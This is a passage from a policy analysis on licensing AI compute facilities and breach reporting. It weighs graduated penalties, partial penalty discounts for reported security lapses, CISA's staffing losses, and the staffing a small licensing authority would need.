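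The authority might hesitate to suspend a license, so operators would be more likely to believe a threat of smaller penalties. The authority could stop the operator from accepting new tenants, close only the affected part of the facility, or place an inspector on site at the operator's expense. It could reserve full suspension for operators that lied to inspectors or destroyed evidence. Any of these steps would put more pressure on an operator than CISA's subpoenas.

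### How much protection a report should earn

A use restriction would make an operator less afraid to report a breach that revealed its own violations, but it could also let a careless operator escape punishment. The earlier calculation can show how large this trade-off is.

Suppose a report would reveal a security lapse that carries a $40 million penalty, hiding a theft carries a further $60 million penalty, and disclosure still costs $5 million. An operator that hid the theft would then lose all three amounts, a total of $105 million, if somebody exposed it.

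| Penalty for a lapse that the operator reports | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure above which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | $45 million | 43% |
| Half the penalty | $25 million | 24% |
| No penalty | $5 million | 5% |

Full protection would make reporting far more attractive. But an operator could then spend less on locks and monitoring, report every break-in on time and never be penalized for its carelessness. Moran's bill comes close to full protection but would still let officials act on independent evidence, which would lead to disputes at a licensed facility. If an inspector found a broken lock the day after the operator reported it, the operator could argue that the inspector knew where to look only because of the report.

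Businesses value such protections. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law for another 10 years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Their support doesn't show that the protections make companies more candid, since companies would presumably welcome protection from lawsuits anyway.

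For a license, a partial discount on penalties seems better than full protection from them. The authority might halve the penalty for a lapse that an operator reported promptly, but give no discount if managers had already known about the lapse and left it unfixed. The authority should always be able to order repairs. An operator might dislike paying for a new lock, but the lock would protect its tenants and cost much less than a penalty.

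### Whether the agencies could act on the reports

Reports do little good if nobody has time to read them, and CISA, which would handle many of the warnings, has lost much of its staff. A letter from five House Democrats, released by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), cited media reports that nearly 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, had left or been removed from active service by mid-2025. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 900 more positions, although officials have also announced plans to rebuild the agency.

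Some of that rebuilding has begun. In *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, Geller (2026) reported in September that the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people, roughly a quarter of the number it had lost. New employees will also need time to learn the work. Funding is another weakness. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's budget prevented CISA from holding its public meetings on CIRCIA in March and April, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026).

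How the losses have affected CISA's work is less clear. Gottumukkala (2026) testified to Congress for the agency in January that it continued to share threat and incident reports and coordinate intelligence across the government. The House Democrats wrote that little was known about the effect of the cuts and asked GAO to investigate. In 2024 GAO reviewed how far the department had carried out 13 of CIRCIA's requirements, but private companies did not yet have to file reports, so the review could not show whether CISA would use them well.

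CISA estimates that it will receive 210,525 reports over 11 years, or more than 50 a day. A report about an AI facility could wait behind reports of ransomware attacks on hospitals and water companies. A licensing authority with eight operators would receive far fewer reports, and its staff could read every one. But they would need to understand accelerators, firmware and AI training, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies, which can pay much more than the government.

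Even a small authority would need at least five people to keep one duty officer at a desk around the clock, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall ill. It would also need analysts to turn reports into warnings and inspectors to check the facilities. License fees could pay for all these staff, and might protect the authority from gaps in federal funding if Congress let it spend the money during a shutdown.

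The authority should record what it does with each report and publish how long it typically takes to warn other operators after receiving one. It could also ask those operators whether the warning helped them find or block an attack. This would begin to supply the evidence that Laube and Böhme lacked, and would show whether a one-hour deadline was worth the burden on operators. If warnings routinely took two weeks to go out, the authority would do better to hire more analysts than to demand faster reports.
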